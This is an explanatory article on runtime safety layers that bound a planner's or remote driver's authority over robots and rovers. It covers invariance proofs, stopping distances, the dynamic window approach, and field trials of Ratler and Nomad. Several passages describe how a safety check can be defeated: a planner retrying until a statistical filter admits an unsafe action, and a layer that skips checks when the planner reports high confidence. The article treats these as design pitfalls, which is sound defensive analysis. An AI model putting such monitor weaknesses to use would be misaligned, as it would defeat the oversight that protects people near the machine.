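# Runtime safety layers that bound a deliberative planner's authority

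## What a runtime safety layer is and what it must prove

A runtime safety layer is a simple component that sits between a decision maker and a machine and can refuse, change or replace the decision maker's commands. The decision maker may be a person, a neural network or a *deliberative planner*, which chooses actions by reasoning ahead about goals, usually without a firm limit on how long it takes. Engineers call this practice *runtime assurance*. They monitor a complex controller during operation and override it when necessary, instead of proving in advance that it is safe.

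The idea also applies to systems without artificial intelligence. Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes a hospital pump that gives a patient more morphine at the press of a button. The drug can kill, and nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump as a whole still has to be safe. Aircraft software poses the same problem. The flight guidance program is too complex to be certified at the highest level, but it steers an autopilot that is certified at that level, and the flight control system as a whole must meet the autopilot's standard.

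### Why engineers cannot simply verify the planner

Verifying a planner would mean proving that its commands are safe and that they arrive in time. On safety, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues acknowledge some progress in proving neural network controllers safe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), but judge that such systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach. The paper's alternative is to restrict the learned controller's authority so that it acts only while the conditions for its safety hold.

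Timing is a separate difficulty because in a *hard real-time* setting, a response after its deadline counts as a failure. *The Challenges of Real-Time AI* (Musliner, Hendler and colleagues, 1994) gives aircraft control and medical monitoring as examples, and stresses that a controller must be predictably "fast enough", not simply fast. Quick responses in tests cannot establish this. Engineers need the *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on how long a piece of code or an action can take.

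No method can bound the running time of every program, because such a method would also solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of telling whether an arbitrary program ever stops (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008, *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem*). Real-time programmers therefore write in a restricted style, with a cap on every loop and little or no recursion. Timing the program on test cases and taking the longest run is common in industry, but it generally underestimates the worst case because the tests miss the worst input.

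Planning is hard to fit into this discipline. According to Musliner and colleagues, programs that search for a plan often have unknown or extremely large worst-case times, and reserving that much time either makes scheduling fail or leaves the processor mostly idle. Algorithms that can stop at any moment and return their best answer so far can meet the deadline, but that answer may be less accurate, so stopping early does not make the system safe.

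Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, measured the contrast on a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright, with a new command due every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 samples, a round trip to a small neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, so the slowest finished 24 microseconds before the deadline. The safety monitor's check on the pendulum's state took at most 0.4 microseconds, and the logic that chooses between controllers took at most 3.2. These two figures are measured maxima, not proved bounds, but engineers can realistically compute bounds for such short, fixed calculations.

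### The constraint set and the safe set

The *constraint set* contains all states that currently break no safety rule. For two aircraft in formation, it might be every arrangement that keeps them at least 30 metres apart. For a car driving toward a wall, it is every state in which the car has not hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues imagine the car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the constraint set, but stopping it in time would take a deceleration of roughly 170 times gravity.

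The *safe set* is the smaller set of states from which some available control can keep the system inside the constraint set forever. For the car, these are the states in which it can still stop before the wall. If the strongest braking is one unit, a car at distance d from the wall and approaching at speed v is in the safe set exactly when v² ≤ 2d. A safety layer has to act at or before the edge of the safe set. Foo's slides on Sha's article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, compare waiting for the edge of the constraint set to stopping a car just before it hits the wall.

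The mathematical property behind "for ever" is *forward invariance*. A set S of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in S never leaves it. With x(t) for the state at time t:

if x(t₀) ∈ S, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀.

A safety layer's guarantee is a proof that some set S inside the constraint set is invariant. Invariance depends on both the machine and its controller, so the same car has a larger S with a controller that brakes hard than with one that brakes gently. The safe set is the largest S that any available control can achieve. Engineers can seldom compute it for a complicated machine, so they use a smaller set that they can prove invariant under one particular fallback. As a result, the layer sometimes intervenes unnecessarily.

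At each step the machine starts in S, and the layer must show that the proposed command will leave it in S at the next check, where the fallback still works. Checking the present state alone does not guarantee this. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum monitor checks only the present state, and they point out that one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. They accepted the risk because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never arose in extensive experiments. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it means this part of their guarantee rests on experience rather than proof.

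### Four ways to bound authority

The simplest power a layer can have is a *veto*, which blocks any command that might lead out of the safe set and passes on the rest. In Sha's account, the layer does not need to check whether a command is good, only whether the system could still recover afterwards. After a veto, the machine still has to do something. A ground vehicle can usually stop in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and needs a safe circle to fly. This is why *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) counts a backup and a condition for switching to it as essential to runtime assurance, which rules out a layer that only raises an alarm.

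A layer can also *modify* the command, typically by computing the safe command closest to the one proposed. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) calls this projection and distinguishes it from replacing the action outright. Hobbs and colleagues note that it makes interventions smoother but requires a harder calculation. Much cruder modifications can also work. In another experiment by Nesti and colleagues, a neural network drove a rover down a corridor, and the layer capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and at 1 metre per second when it was nearer still. The experimenters then doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The caps took effect on the bends, and the rover still completed the course.

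*Switching* transfers control from the complex controller to a simple, trusted *safety controller*, as in the Simplex architecture. The layer only has to choose between two controllers, but the change can be abrupt, and control may switch rapidly back and forth near the edge of the safe set, which wears out actuators. The designer therefore also has to decide when to return control to the complex controller. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic for transferring control between redundant systems has its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect.

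Finally, a layer can accept only plans that a compiler has already turned into *guaranteed reactions*. In the robot control architecture CIRCA, the planner does not control the machine directly. Its plans run as a schedule of simple reactions, each with a known worst-case execution time. Musliner and colleagues describe such a system as "intelligent about real-time" rather than "intelligent in real-time". The planner can take as long as it needs because the reactions already in place protect the machine while planning continues.

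### What every guarantee assumes

A proof of invariance is about a mathematical model. It holds for a physical machine only if the model is correct, the sensors are adequate, the safety layer runs on time, and faults in the planner cannot affect the layer.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety layer's guarantees are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model used to derive them. The usual remedy is to model a range of possible behaviours and prove invariance for all of them. Nesti and colleagues ran a weaker check on their pendulum. They varied the model's parameters by 5%, sampled states along the edge of the region they had classed as recoverable, and found that recovery succeeded from all of them. They acknowledge that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee. For the rover, whose wheels slipped on the corridor floor, they set the safety distances by experiment.

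**Adequate sensing.** A layer can only protect against dangers that its sensors reveal, and Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove how strict this limit is. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another, such as driving on when the road is clear and when something is lying in the fog. Let α be the chance that the layer admits the action in the dangerous state, β the chance that it refuses the action in the harmless state, and δ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how well the sensors tell the two states apart. Then

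α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the sensors cannot distinguish the two states at all, δ is 0, and a layer that admits the action at most 1% of the time when it is dangerous must also refuse it at least 99% of the time when it is harmless. No check on the same sensor data can do better. The designer can rule out the dangerous state in advance, or the layer can restrict the machine to actions that are safe in both states, such as driving slowly, and otherwise hand over to the fallback.

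*Towards Safe World Models* points out that a safety layer and a planner can fail together if both rely on the same corrupted camera stream or map. Nesti and colleagues partly avoided this by having the rover's safety layer use only a laser rangefinder, not the camera. But the network also used the laser data, so a laser fault would have affected both it and the safety layer.

The safety layer must meet its own deadlines, because a correct veto is useless if it comes too late. On the pendulum, the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds at the highest priority. It also checked that the neural network had delivered a fresh command, so the layer could handle a late command like any other fault.

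A safety layer must be isolated from the planner's faults. Course slides from the University of Illinois state the rule as "use but do not depend on", meaning that a critical component may use a less reliable one, provided its critical service survives any fault the other can have. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety functions on one chip, but in two virtual machines with separate processors and memory, and only the virtual machine with the safety functions could command the motors. Some regulators go further. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* reports that Canadian rules require complete separation between a nuclear plant's safety systems and its control systems.

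A leak in the safety layer's isolation from the planner may not be obvious. Wan and colleagues give the example of a layer that skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence. A planner that always reports high confidence is then never checked.

### Why the layer is easier to verify

Sha uses a sorting example to explain how the arrangement saves effort. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify. They also have a slow one that they can verify, bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring items until none are out of order. Sorting the list correctly is the critical property, and speed is only desirable.

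Sha puts the two programs in separate virtual machines and gives the fast one access to the list only through a small, verified object that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. Without that restriction, it could return a sorted list of the wrong items. A timer limits how long the fast program may run, based on the speed its makers promise. If it finishes in time, the verified object checks the order of the items in one pass, which takes time proportional to the length of the list. If the list passes, it becomes the output. If the check fails or the timer runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

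The result is always a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that a human could replace that program. The proof covers the restricted access, the check, the timer and bubble sort, but not the fast program. Foo's slides describe an earlier version in which bubble sort ran on the fast program's output. This takes little time when the output is already sorted, but the version in the slides does not handle a fast program that never finishes.

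Often no test can show whether a steering command is correct, so a runtime safety layer checks a weaker property, that the machine will still be recoverable after the command. This is enough for safety, but it doesn't ensure that the machine reaches its goal. Checking only recoverability also keeps the proof small. Hobbs and colleagues observe that the layer's verification can ignore the planner's performance goals, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the planner.

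Wan and colleagues show that this last advantage depends on the check's accuracy. The sorting check is never wrong, so the fast program could safely submit any number of attempts, but many checks on learned controllers are statistical. Suppose that a layer admits 5% of unsafe actions, that its errors are independent, and that the planner keeps proposing unsafe actions until one gets through. The chance that one gets through is 40% within ten attempts and 92% within fifty. This doesn't require a malicious planner, since retrying after a refusal is a normal way to run one.

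They propose that the layer compute a set of admissible actions from its own estimate of the state, without relying on the planner's claims about its proposals, and let through only actions in that set. The probability of a safety violation is then at most Γ + Σεₜ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the range the layer considers possible, εₜ is the probability of an error in computing the set at step t, and η is the risk left over in the design-time proof. If the computation is deterministic and engineers have shown it to be correct, every εₜ is zero. The bound has no term for the planner, and it holds even if someone replaces the planner during operation. The theorem assumes that the layer finishes its computation before the machine acts, so the bound doesn't account for lateness.

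## Obstacle stopping in mobile robots

An indoor robot is one of the easier machines to protect, because stopping is nearly always a workable fallback. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot whose lowest control layer does little except avoid contact with objects. A second layer makes the robot wander, and a third sends it toward distant places. Brooks called the design a *subsumption architecture* because a higher layer can subsume the role of a lower one by replacing its signals. He debugged the lowest layer first and never changed it afterwards. It keeps running even when the layers above it produce no output.

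The lowest layer turns readings from a ring of twelve sonars into a rough map of the obstacles around the robot. Two reactions use this map. One sends a halt signal that stops any forward motion whenever something is directly ahead. The other treats every detected object as a repulsive force, adds the forces up, and drives the robot away when the total becomes significant. The robot therefore stops short of furniture and retreats from people who approach it.

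Higher layers can override some of these reactions. When the robot is wandering, the second layer combines its chosen heading with the repulsive forces, and the resulting command replaces the retreat command. No higher layer blocks the halt signal in the wiring that Brooks describes, but the architecture allows a new layer to block any signal in the layers below. The halt reaction is therefore independent of the planner only as long as nobody adds a connection that blocks it.

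The robot spent several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". He acknowledges that a fast object or a very cluttered room could cause a collision. Two people working together could also herd the robot almost anywhere, including through doors. Brooks does not calculate how far ahead the robot must detect an obstacle to halt in time, and a guarantee against collisions has to start with that distance.

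### How much room a robot needs to stop

The calculation depends on four quantities: the robot's speed v, the braking rate b it can always achieve, its greatest acceleration A, and the longest delay ε between one control decision and the next. The delay includes the time for sensing, computing and motor response.

In the worst case, the robot checks its surroundings, finds them clear and accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. During the delay it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + Aε)²/2b. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, write the sum as

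D = v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The first term is the braking distance from the present speed, and the rest is the cost of the delay.

Suppose an indoor robot moves at 1 metre per second, can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared, and makes a decision every quarter of a second. If it accelerates until its next decision, it travels 0.28 metres and reaches 1.25 metres per second, then needs another 0.78 metres to stop. The total is 1.06 metres, compared with 0.5 metres if it brakes immediately. Starting at 2 metres per second, the total is 3.06 metres. If a slippery floor halves its braking, the robot needs 1.84 metres when starting at 1 metre per second.

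A simple safety layer lets the robot accelerate if the nearest obstacle is farther away than D and otherwise makes it brake fully. This makes the motion jerky. Mitsch and colleagues also give a version that tests the proposed acceleration. The example robot needs only 0.75 metres of clearance to keep a constant speed, so at 0.9 metres from a wall it may keep its speed for another quarter of a second, but it may not accelerate fully.

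### The dynamic window approach

*The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1997) presents the *dynamic window approach*, which applies the stopping test to robots that can steer. It tests every combination of forward speed and turning rate that the robot could adopt next. Each combination corresponds to a circular arc, or to a straight line if the turning rate is zero.

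The dynamic window method was tested on RHINO, a wheeled robot with 24 sonars and a pair of cameras. Thrun, Bücken and colleagues describe the calculation, which RHINO repeated every 0.25 seconds, in *Map Learning and High-Speed Navigation in RHINO*. The program first uses the limits of the motors to determine which velocities the robot can reach within the next interval. This small region around the present velocity is the dynamic window. The program then removes every velocity that would make a collision unavoidable even if the robot braked as hard as possible after the interval. The remaining velocities are called *admissible*.

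Suppose the example robot is moving at 1 metre per second and has an obstacle 0.8 metres straight ahead. Within a quarter of a second it can reach any speed from 0.75 to 1.25 metres per second. If it adopted the new speed at once, held it for that quarter of a second and then braked, it could stop in time from any speed up to about 1.04 metres per second. The program discards higher speeds for driving straight ahead but may keep them for an arc that leads past the obstacle.

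The planner's goal enters only now. The program gives each admissible velocity a score,

score = −α₁·|heading error| + α₂·clearance + α₃·speed,

and the robot adopts the velocity with the highest. The heading error is the angle between the robot's direction after the interval and the direction of the planner's current sub-goal. Clearance is the free distance along the arc, and the three α values are weights that the designer chooses. If the planner asks for a sharp turn through a doorway and the robot is moving too fast to make it, that turn is not among the options. A poor sub-goal can waste time, but it cannot make an inadmissible velocity admissible.

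This division also suits the planner's timing. According to Thrun and colleagues, computing a route from scratch on a 30-by-30-metre map took between 2 and 10 seconds on a workstation of the time, or 8 to 40 control intervals. Revising an existing route usually took less than a second. The collision avoidance program worked directly from sensor readings from about the last three seconds, so it could react to a person who was not on the map.

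Fox and colleagues report that the method safely controlled RHINO at up to 95 centimetres per second among people. In a cluttered corridor, using only sonar, the robot reached 90 centimetres per second, slowed to about 20 at the narrowest point and averaged 65. Thrun and colleagues add that the robot's momentum matters above about 30 centimetres per second, since a program that ignored it could easily cause a collision by trying to turn at high speed. These tests show that the method was practical at walking pace, but they do not give a collision rate or show that the stopping test was correct in every case.

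### What the proofs establish

Mitsch and colleagues built a mathematical model of the method that covers both the robot's decisions and its physical motion. They proved the model's properties with KeYmaera, a computer program for checking such proofs. The original method treats changes of speed as immediate, but their model more realistically limits the robot's acceleration and braking.

The modelled controller can always brake. A stopped robot may remain stopped, and a robot may choose a new arc only if that arc passes the distance test. The proof shows that the distance to every obstacle always stays greater than v²/2b, the braking distance. This condition extends the safe set for a car approaching a wall to a robot that steers. The test with D keeps the robot in the safe set because D allows for the longest delay and the strongest acceleration. The result holds for all values of speed,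 braking, acceleration and delay, so engineers can use their own robot's figures without repeating the proof.

With stationary obstacles, the result is *static safety*: the robot never hits anything. Moving obstacles make this impossible to promise, because someone can always run into a robot that is standing in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove *passive safety*, which means that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. The only assumption about the obstacles' behaviour is a maximum speed V. They may move in any direction and may even chase the robot. The robot must then allow for an obstacle that heads straight for it until it has stopped, which adds

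V(ε + (v + Aε)/b)

to the required distance. For a person walking at 1.5 metres per second toward the example robot, the addition is 2.25 metres.

A passively safe robot can still stop right in front of somebody who has no time to react. *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to stop. If the obstacle moves at a speed of at most V, reacts within time τ and can brake at a rate of at least bₒ, this adds V²/(2bₒ) + τV to the required separation. For a person who walks at 1.5 metres per second, reacts within one second and slows at 1.5 metres per second squared, the extra distance is 2.25 metres.

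| Property | What the robot guarantees | Assumptions about obstacles | Distance for the example robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits an obstacle | They do not move | 1.06 m |
| Passive safety | It is at rest if a collision happens | Known maximum speed | 3.31 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It stops in time and leaves obstacles room to stop | Known maximum speed, reaction time and minimum braking | 5.56 m |

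The stronger guarantees require more room and more knowledge of other people's behaviour. Passive friendly safety also depends on the obstacle stopping. If a person has room to stop but keeps walking, a collision can still happen without contradicting the theorem.

Mitsch and colleagues extend the passive safety proof to imperfect equipment. If the robot's estimate of its position can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the required distance grows by 10 centimetres. If the brakes may deliver only half their nominal force, the robot must assume half in its calculations. Other versions cover errors in the measured speed and obstacles that change direction between the robot's decisions. All of these need a firm bound on the error, because a bound that holds only 99% of the time makes the guarantee probabilistic.

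The simplest distance test is also more cautious than necessary because it ignores the shape of the arc. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot driving round a circle so small that it never gets more than 0.64 metres from its starting point. At 4 metres per second with a one-second delay, the simple test counts the full 4 metres travelled during the delay. They prove a second test that measures the obstacle's distance from the circle, and the robot may choose an arc that passes either test.

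Mitsch and colleagues note that these results also apply to planners other than the dynamic window approach if a runtime check compares each proposed command with the proved conditions. The proofs cover the control method and the robot's motion, but not the program that runs on the robot. For the program, they cite separate work that used another proof tool, Isabelle, to verify a C program against the specification of the dynamic window algorithm.

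### Obstacles that the sensors miss

Lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, have difficulty with glass doors, highly reflective surfaces and small or irregular objects, according to *How Mobile Robots Avoid Obstacles*, a guide from Slamtec, which sells lidar sensors. The guide recommends adding ultrasonic sensors, which detect glass but have a short range and recognise shapes such as table legs poorly.

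RHINO had the same problem with different sensors. In one hallway its sonars missed two chairs that absorbed sound, while its stereo cameras detected the chairs but missed a glass door. Thrun and colleagues combined the sonar and stereo maps by keeping the higher estimate of occupancy at each point, so an obstacle detected by either sensor stayed on the map. For the collision avoidance program they added a separate vision module that processed at least one image per second and usually detected objects the size of a bottle from up to 5 metres away. If the example robot had to wait one second between decisions, it would need 3.5 metres to stop, which is within that range.

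The distance proofs assume that the robot can detect every relevant obstacle, so they don't cover a pane of glass it fails to detect. Mitsch and colleagues relax this assumption for one kind of blind spot, the area outside a sensor's field of view. Their *passive orientation safety* makes the robot responsible only for obstacles that were visible when it chose its arc, and requires it to be able to stop before leaving the area it could see then. Anything that enters from outside that area has to avoid the robot. This division of responsibility is reasonable on a road with lanes, but less so in a corridor full of children.

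### Moving obstacles, freezing and bad places to stop

Dobrevski and Skočaj's *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach* describes the dynamic window approach as one of the most commonly used methods for local navigation, but notes that it does not address moving obstacles. If the example robot treats an approaching pedestrian as stationary, it allows 1.06 metres when passive safety requires 3.31. Frequent sensor updates reduce the danger, as RHINO's tests among people suggest, but do not remove it.

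To be certain of avoiding moving obstacles, a robot would have to stay out of *inevitable collision states*. The paper *Inevitable collision states* defines these as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does. They are the states outside the safe set. They are easy to find for a slow robot facing a wall, and *The region of inevitable collision* notes that at low speeds they nearly coincide with the obstacle. The distance from the wall at which the example robot can no longer avoid a collision grows from half a centimetre at 0.1 metres per second to 2 metres at 2 metres per second.

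To guarantee permanent safety among moving obstacles, the robot would have to know their future paths. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations of these states are either too cautious or fail to guarantee safety. It also reports that permanent safety is impossible to ensure in general, though the paper achieves it in two special cases. Passive safety is a weaker guarantee that requires the robot to predict only what could reach it before it stops.

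Even this weaker guarantee can immobilise a robot. To accelerate fully from rest, the example robot needs to be 0.81 metres from the nearest pedestrian, and even the gentlest start requires about 0.38 metres. If people stand closer than that, it may not move at all, because the calculation assumes that anyone might walk straight into it. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, find that avoiding every inevitable collision state in a crowd makes a robot stop and wait too often. They propose estimating the probability of a collision instead, taking into account that people may react to the robot. This lets the robot keep moving, but its designers must accept some chance of a collision.

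A robot can also get stuck without a crowd. Thrun and colleagues note that a U-shaped obstacle easily traps a robot relying on local collision avoidance, which is why RHINO needed a planner to choose its sub-goals. Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, likewise say that the original method is safe by construction but can fail to reach its goal. Proving that a robot will arrive is harder than proving that it will not crash. Mitsch and colleagues prove that their robot can reach a waypoint on a straight lane, but only when no obstacles are in the way. They observe that an unrestricted obstacle could keep moving to block each new route.

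Stopping can be dangerous. Brooks gives the example of a robot inspecting railway track when a train approaches. The robot should get off the rails rather than stop or continue the inspection. If it stops on the track, it satisfies passive safety even if the train destroys it. Passive friendly safety would require it to leave the train enough room to brake. A train moving at 30 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 450 metres to stop, excluding the driver's reaction time, which is far beyond the range of the robot's sonars.

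If a train approached a robot on a straight track, Brooks's retreat reaction would at least make the robot move, but the repulsive force would push it along the track, directly away from the train. To step sideways, the robot would have to use the fact that trains stay on rails, and neither of the two reactions in its lowest layer uses that kind of knowledge.

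## Safeguarded teleoperation of planetary rovers

*Teleoperation* means controlling a machine from a distance. In *safeguarded teleoperation*, a program on the machine checks the driver's commands and can change or refuse them. The decision maker above the safety layer is a person, who may judge routes well but sees the ground through a camera and after a delay. This makes the driver a harder problem than finding a safe action, since a rover on the Moon has no traffic to avoid and can usually protect itself by stopping.

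### Why a driver on Earth cannot steer by reflex

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a driver on Earth sees the effect of a command at least 2.6 seconds after giving it. Relay stations and image processing add to the delay. A signal to Mars can take more than 20 minutes each way.

Even a delay of a few seconds matters, as drivers found with Nomad, a 725-kilogram rover that crossed part of Chile's Atacama Desert in 1997, driven by operators thousands of kilometres away. According to Wettergreen, Bapna and colleagues, in *Developing Nomad for Robotic Exploration of the Atacama Desert*, its panoramic pictures reached the drivers about 5 seconds late. At its top speed of half a metre per second, Nomad covered 2.5 metres in that time, slightly more than its own length. Novices steered mainly by the pictures and tended to oversteer at top speed, as one would expect if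 they saw no response to a turn, turned further, and then got the effect of both commands. Experienced drivers made more use of the compass, position and tilt displays.

Camera images also limit what a remote driver can perceive. An ordinary camera on a robot covers perhaps 35 to 60 degrees, so the driver cannot see what lies beside the wheels. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) add in *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* that remote drivers have difficulty estimating distances, detecting obstacles and forming a mental model of the surroundings. Simmons, Krotkov and colleagues (1995) note in *Mixed-Mode Control of Navigation for a Lunar Rover* that drivers often also become tired and disoriented when there is a time delay.

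Drivers traditionally handle communication delay by moving the rover a short distance, stopping, and waiting for a new image. This wastes most of the rover's time and still leaves the driver to recognise every hazard. Safeguarding moves that task to the rover. Nomad produced a new terrain map every two seconds and, at its top safeguarded speed of 43 centimetres per second, travelled 0.86 metres between maps. At the same speed, it would travel more than 2 metres before a driver reacting to a five-second-old image could send the order to brake.

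### From stereo images to a steering command

Carnegie Mellon University developed this approach on Ratler, a four-wheeled prototype lunar rover built by Sandia National Laboratories. *Experience with Rover Navigation for Lunar-Like Terrains* (Simmons, Krotkov and colleagues, 1995) describes a system in which the user and an obstacle avoidance program that works from stereo terrain maps both recommend steering directions. An *arbiter* combines the recommendations into one command. The work is divided this way because people usually have good judgement about routes, while autonomous systems tend to be short-sighted.

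The map starts with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby rock appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant hill at almost the same position. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have focal length f, a point whose position differs by d between the images lies at a distance of

Z = fB/d.

A small error in the disparity d matters more for distant points, where d is small. At twice the distance, the same matching error produces about four times the error in the depth Z. Stereo cameras are therefore much more useful for measuring the next few metres than for planning a route to the horizon.

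Nomad used a more developed version of Ratler's stereo system. According to Wettergreen and colleagues, its program converted the stereo distances into an overhead map of ground heights, merged it with earlier maps, and then marked steep slopes, obstacles, drop-offs and areas it could not see. Treating unseen ground as a potential hazard is important because a ditch may show up only as a gap in the map.

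The program then evaluated the arcs the rover could follow over the next 10 metres. For each arc, it assessed how far the rover would roll and pitch, whether its body would clear the ground, and whether its wheels would meet too high a step, and then marked the arc safe or unsafe. The arbiter combined this safety analysis with the driver's preferred direction and any more distant goal.

Suppose the driver orders the rover straight ahead. If the ground is clear, the arbiter passes the command on. If a rock blocks the straight path but an arc slightly to the left is safe, the rover takes that arc instead. If every arc is unsafe, it stops. As in the dynamic window approach, the driver's preference affects only the choice among safe arcs. A simple weighted average would not give this protection, because a strong enough preference could outweigh the danger.

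Merging maps also requires an accurate estimate of the rover's position. An error of a few centimetres between two images can make a flat patch look like a step, or put one rock on the map twice. Nomad's program kept only a 20 by 20 metre window because older data no longer lined up reliably with the rover's position.

Ratler's developers had run into the same problem. In *Safeguarded Teleoperation for Lunar Rovers*, Krotkov, Simmons and colleagues (1996) report that they halved the error in *dead reckoning*, which estimates the rover's position from its own measured motion. They also made the controller 18 times faster and replaced a planner that evaluated individual paths with one that evaluated areas of terrain, which avoided the trouble with merging maps. An area-based planner first rates patches of ground, then scores an arc by the patches it crosses.

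### Ratler's field trials

In work reported in 1995, Ratler drove itself over a kilometre of natural outdoor terrain. The 1996 trial was a 10-kilometre traverse that included malicious drivers, and Krotkov and colleagues concluded that the safeguarding was effective even against them. Malicious drivers are a more demanding test than ordinary ones, who avoid most rocks anyway and may complete a run with little help from the safety layer.

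For the next trial, described in *Field Trials of a Prototype Lunar Rover under Multi-Sensor Safeguarded Teleoperation Control*, Krotkov, Hebert and colleagues (1997) added a laser that scanned a line across the ground about a metre ahead of the rover four times a second. The laser missed no obstacles and gave few false alarms. The complete system guided Ratler for 43 kilometres but still failed 0.8 times per kilometre, or about 34 times in all.

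If failures at that rate occurred independently, the chance of driving one kilometre without any would be about 45%, and the chance of driving 10 kilometres without any would be about 1 in 3,000. A failure in a field trial might not end a lunar mission, but any failure that required someone to walk over and restart the rover would be far more serious on the Moon. The laser had a perfect detection record, but the rover depended on much more than that sensor.

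### Nomad's 223 kilometres

The Nomad rover travelled 223.5 kilometres in 45 days, and members of the public at a science centre in Pittsburgh drove it remotely for part of the way. In safeguarded mode, the rover overrode dangerous commands by stopping or steering around the obstacle (Bapna, Rollins and colleagues, *The Atacama Desert Trek*, 1998). The mode was available throughout the expedition, but the drivers seldom used it.

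| Driving mode | Who or what chose the direction | Stereo hazard check | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Remote driver | Off | More than 130 km |
| Patterned search | Program following a grid or a list of points | Not used | 63 km |
| Autonomous driving | Navigation program on the rover | On | 21 km |
| Safeguarded teleoperation | Remote driver, subject to the check | On | About 7 km |

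Nomad's stereo check was active for about 28 kilometres, an eighth of the journey. In direct teleoperation, the rover still had internal safeguards such as tilt sensors, but these react to the ground already under the wheels and cannot detect a rock ahead.

Novices drove about 65 kilometres, at least 58 of them outside safeguarded mode, largely because of a network fault. Connecting the driver's interface to the safeguarding program took from a few seconds to more than 20 minutes. The fault occurred only over the live satellite link and had not appeared in trials in the United States. With visitors waiting to drive, it was easier to leave the safeguards off. The expedition showed that novices could drive a rover remotely after a few minutes' instruction, but it gave much less evidence about how well the safeguards protected them.

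Wettergreen and colleagues report that Nomad avoided all obstacles where the check was active. It sometimes stopped in front of one and could not continue, because the software's model of the new steering mechanism was incomplete and the rover could not always turn on the spot. A human operator then had to back it away. The stop had prevented a collision but left the operator with a problem they had not chosen and might not have foreseen.

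Nomad's driving also showed that a safety check gives a rover little guidance about where to go. For its first 1.7 autonomous kilometres, the rover wandered without a goal and only avoided obstacles. It once came across an access road, the safest route available, and followed it for nearly 400 metres.

### When the rover refuses

A driver who orders a left turn and sees the rover stop may suspect a lost command, a broken motor or a hazard. Repeating the order makes sense after a communication fault but is useless if the safeguards will refuse it again. Nomad's operators had a three-dimensional display of the rover but not the detailed terrain map that the program used to judge the arcs, because the rover did not transmit it. Many found the display misleading without the surrounding ground and chose not to use it.

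*A Safeguarded Teleoperation Controller* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2001) describes a controller for mobile robots in unknown terrain. It supports several degrees of cooperation, from direct steering to supervisory control, in which the operator gives the robot a task and monitors its progress. Its safeguards cover obstacles, tilt, power and communication, so the robot can stop for many reasons that a camera image would not show.

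A later system built on this controller tells the driver why the robot stopped and asks what to do. Fong, Thorpe and Baur list the possible messages in *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*. If the cause is low power or high temperature, the system asks for a new safety level. If it is a rollover danger, the system asks whether somebody can come over and help, which is possible in a laboratory but not on Mars. If it is a collision danger, the system asks whether to disable the safeguards.

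An *override* of this kind lets the operator correct false alarms. In one test, the experimenters put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The robot stopped when its sonar detected the obstacle, then sent the operator a picture and asked whether it could drive through. The operator answered yes, and the robot continued. Tall grass is a more practical example, since a sensor may register it as a solid barrier even when a wheeled robot could push through it.

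But an override also returns the safety decision to a person who may have less information than the sensors provide. To limit this risk, the system asks each question only of users whose accuracy score, from 0 to 100, meets that question's minimum. The question about disabling the safeguards after a collision warning requires a score of 100, which only experts are given. The question about turning them back on requires 50. Novices have a score of 30, so the system asks them neither question.

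These scores are assumed for each type of user and are not based on tests of the person at the controls. An expert who is tired or looking at a misleading image still has a score of 100. Fong and colleagues recognise that a robot may need to weigh people's answers instead of accepting them without question. They also warn that a system that adapts to its user is harder to verify, because its control flow changes with the situation and failures may be hard to reproduce.

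Their 2003 study with eight volunteers shows how an override can become routine. Two users noticed that the robot asked "Can I drive through?" whenever it reached a tight space, so they began steering it into narrow openings on purpose, waiting for the question and answering yes. The other users could not get through such gaps at all. The technique was perhaps safe in a laboratory where the two users could judge the gap from the picture, but the question was designed for doubtful cases, not ordinary driving.

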